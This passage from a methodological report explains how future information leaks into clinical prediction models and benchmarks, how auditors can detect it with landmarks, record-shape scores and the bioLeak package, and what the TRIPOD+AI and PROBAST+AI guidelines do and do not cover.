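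Their choice of notes has a more obvious problem. For patients who stayed longer, they excluded only the notes from the day before discharge onwards. A patient who went home on day 5 could therefore contribute a note from day 2, which shows that he did not leave on day 1. Masking words may not hide this, but using only notes from the day of surgery for everyone would.

### Telling a model the time is not enough

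Chen and colleagues tried leaving the record whole and telling the model which day it was. They tested five large language models on advice about diagnosis and treatment, not survival prediction. For 96 admissions, the models received all test results and other findings from the whole stay, but not the doctors' own assessments. The instructions told the models to make a decision due at an earlier point in the stay and stated that point explicitly.

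In 51.2 per cent of the decisions before the final one, the models openly relied on results that did not exist yet. The share ranged from 21.6 to 83.9 per cent across models. Another AI model did the counting. A simpler count of decisions that cited a later item by its code gave 52.8 per cent. Both counts miss any use of later results that the models did not mention.

Grading against the final diagnosis hid the problem. The models' working diagnosis matched the final one in 90.9 per cent of these decisions when they had the complete record, and in 87.4 per cent when they received the evidence step by step. But the share of decisions that were defensible on the evidence available at the time was only 41.9 per cent with the complete record, compared with 69.7 per cent with step-by-step evidence. The AI judge was stricter than the physicians who checked a sample of its ratings, so these two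 percentages are uncertain, but the same judge graded both versions, so the difference between them should be more reliable.

On a public set of teaching cases, adding the later findings raised the models' average score from 0.480 to 0.528 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a benchmark that includes such findings gives higher scores to models that use future information.

### What the shape of a record predicts

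In a finished file, the number of entries a person has and the date of the last one depend on whether that person died. To check whether this affects the model's inputs, the auditor computes three quantities from the input data and again from the rebuilt records, and uses each alone as a risk score.

In the earlier waiting list of 1,000 patients, 100 die at an even rate over a year. Suppose staff update every record at listing and every 30 days after that, regardless of the patient's condition. By day 365 each survivor has 13 updates, and nearly everyone who died has fewer. The rule "fewer updates, higher risk" has an AUC of 0.99 for death within the year. At a landmark on day 180, everyone still waiting has seven updates, and the rule's AUC is 0.5.

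If a model uses the time since the last entry in a patient's file, the direction of its association with death can help reveal leakage. When this gap is measured up to the extraction date, a long gap predicts death because entries stop after a patient dies. If it is instead measured back from a real prediction time, a short gap is more likely to be the bad sign, since doctors test sicker patients more often. A model in which long gaps predict death therefore probably used gaps calculated from the finished file, although patients who have dropped out of care could produce the same pattern.

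Ranking patients by length of follow-up gives a C-index of exactly 1 in any survival dataset, with or without leakage, because in every comparable pair the patient who had the event first also has the shorter follow-up. This result matters only if the model had access to that length, either directly or through totals and counts that grow with it.

If all three quantities score about 0.5 in the model's inputs, future information is probably not leaking through these routes, but it could still leak through a last creatinine value or an "ever" flag. A higher score in the rebuilt record is not in itself a fault, because the time a patient has already spent waiting may affect his risk.

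### Landmarks, replacements and removals

The next test is to score the model at several landmarks, such as listing, six months and one year, both as published and after retraining on data cut off at each landmark. The first score is the accuracy a hospital would get by installing the published model, and the second is the accuracy the data can support. In the experiment by Yang, Wang and colleagues on back-dated diagnoses, the two scores differed widely.

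If the model predicts about as well at listing as it did in the paper, the published accuracy was a fair measure of its ability to forecast. If it predicts well at six months but poorly at listing, it depends on information recorded while patients wait, and it can still be useful for later decisions. A large drop in accuracy at every landmark suggests that the original test used later values or had a much shorter horizon than the paper claims.

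Small drops in AUC should be interpreted cautiously. Roth found that 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated in the usual way from five-fold cross-validation contained the AUC measured on separate data only 55 per cent of the time.

The auditor should replace each suspect input with its version from the rebuilt record, and delete the input only if no such version exists. Deleting a legitimate predictor also lowers accuracy, so a drop alone does not prove a leak. Related columns can carry the same information, as in the study of diabetes after weight-loss surgery, so the auditor should also remove suspect inputs as a group.

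A test of whether certain columns leak has to keep everything else the same, including the division of patients into training and test sets. In the *bioLeak* case study of 2,015 ovarian cancer samples, a careful analysis had an AUC of 0.610 and a deliberately leaking one had an AUC of 0.810. The planted leaking columns accounted for 0.093 of the difference, dropping a step that preselected genes for 0.072, and splitting the samples at random instead of by study for 0.035. An auditor who changed all three at once would have attributed the full 0.200 to the columns, about twice their actual effect.

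### What software can and cannot detect

*bioLeak* automatically checks for nearly identical samples on both sides of the split, tests whether the outcome is associated with a laboratory or study site, and scans each input for a suspiciously close link to the outcome. It also shuffles the outcomes to see whether the model still beats chance.

The scan of single inputs catches blatant copies of the outcome. In simulations it flagged such a copy in all 50 datasets, but it never flagged the three other planted leaks, one of which was a future laboratory value. Its default threshold corresponds to an AUC of about 0.95 for a single input, so it would miss the crisis marker from the waiting-list example (0.875) and the blank treatment-time field in the lung cancer registry (about 0.65). It also missed a noisy copy of the outcome in the ovarian cancer data. A joint scan of all the inputs did react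 to the planted columns, but in simulations with real predictors it also reacted to clean data.

The shuffling test has the same weakness, because it detects any predictive signal, whether or not it comes from leakage. In datasets of 100 patients with a real signal, the test was positive for 65 per cent of those with look-ahead leakage and 57 per cent of those without leakage. With 500 patients per dataset, it was positive for nearly all datasets of both kinds.

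The scan does not yet work for survival outcomes. An analyst can instead use death within a fixed horizon as the outcome, if follow-up is long enough for everyone. The paper warns that the package "does not prove the absence of leakage", because it can examine only the data it receives.

Testing on later patients is another common safeguard. Roth compared random splits with training on earlier rows and testing on later ones. Only 14 of the datasets outside finance had genuine timestamps. On those 14, random splits gave an AUC 0.023 higher on average, after adjusting for the size of the training set, and the gap was positive in 57 per cent of them. On 92 currency datasets, where the past should hardly predict the future, the gap was −0.006.

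The average gap of 0.023 may depend heavily on the result for credit card fraud, where the gap was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows but 0.013 on the full data. If the average includes the larger figure, replacing it with the smaller one would lower the average to about 0.015.

The small gap is weak evidence about registries because Roth's collection does not represent medical records, and testing on later patients does not remove any values recorded after the time of prediction.

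### Warning signs in a published paper

Readers without the data can check the methods section for the prediction time. If it is missing or depends on the outcome, as in "24 hours before death", the reported accuracy may not describe any forecast a doctor could make.

A large gain in accuracy from replacing static inputs with updated ones is another reason to check for leakage. In the earlier examples, newer measurements added between 0.016 (family practices) and 0.06 (intensive care) to the C-index or AUC, whereas the heart waiting-list model with a C-index of 0.94 gained 0.14. A gain that size is possible, but the paper should show it on the same patients at a stated landmark.

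The inclusion criteria may depend on future events, as in "complete follow-up", "at least two measurements" or "survived to discharge". Careful researchers use such criteria too. For example, the American part of Chen and colleagues' audit includes only patients who survived, avoided intensive care and stayed two to eight days. This does little harm for comparing AI systems on the same cases, but the results would not apply to everyone a doctor admits.

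Many papers also rank the inputs by importance. Inputs near the top are suspicious if their names contain "last", "total", "final" or "ever", as are palliative care codes, reasons for leaving the list and lengths of stay. If the prediction horizon is long and the data include recent patients, the date-only benchmark is needed.

None of these signs proves a leak, but a reader can check for one by asking the authors for a table of each test patient's prediction date and the date of their latest input. If any input is dated after the prediction, the test used future information.

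### What the reporting guidelines cover

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that studies of medical prediction models should report, some of which help a reader check for leakage. Studies must define every predictor, including how and when it was measured. Another item in the *TRIPOD+AI Checklist* covers the model's intended purpose and its place in the patient's care, from which a reader can sometimes work out the prediction time.

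TRIPOD+AI is a reporting guideline, so a paper that openly described using each patient's last creatinine would comply. The guideline's glossary defines a predictor without reference to time and has no entry for leakage.

PROBAST+AI, a tool for assessing published models, covers whether the predictors are available when doctors would use the model and whether data leakage is a risk, according to the review *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*. It has 34 questions, 16 on how researchers built a model and 18 on how they evaluated it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*. For the evaluation questions, "no" or "probably no" indicates a high risk of bias, and assessors can also answer "no information".

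Assessors can answer that question only if the paper gives the dates, and nearly all the kidney disease studies that Suleiman and colleagues reviewed reported too little to answer it. A "high risk" rating also does not show whether the leak added 0.02 or 0.3 to the AUC.

Neither guideline has a separate item for when a value reached the database. An author could correctly report that staff measured creatinine on day 183, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that the registry received the value on day 260, two months after the prediction.
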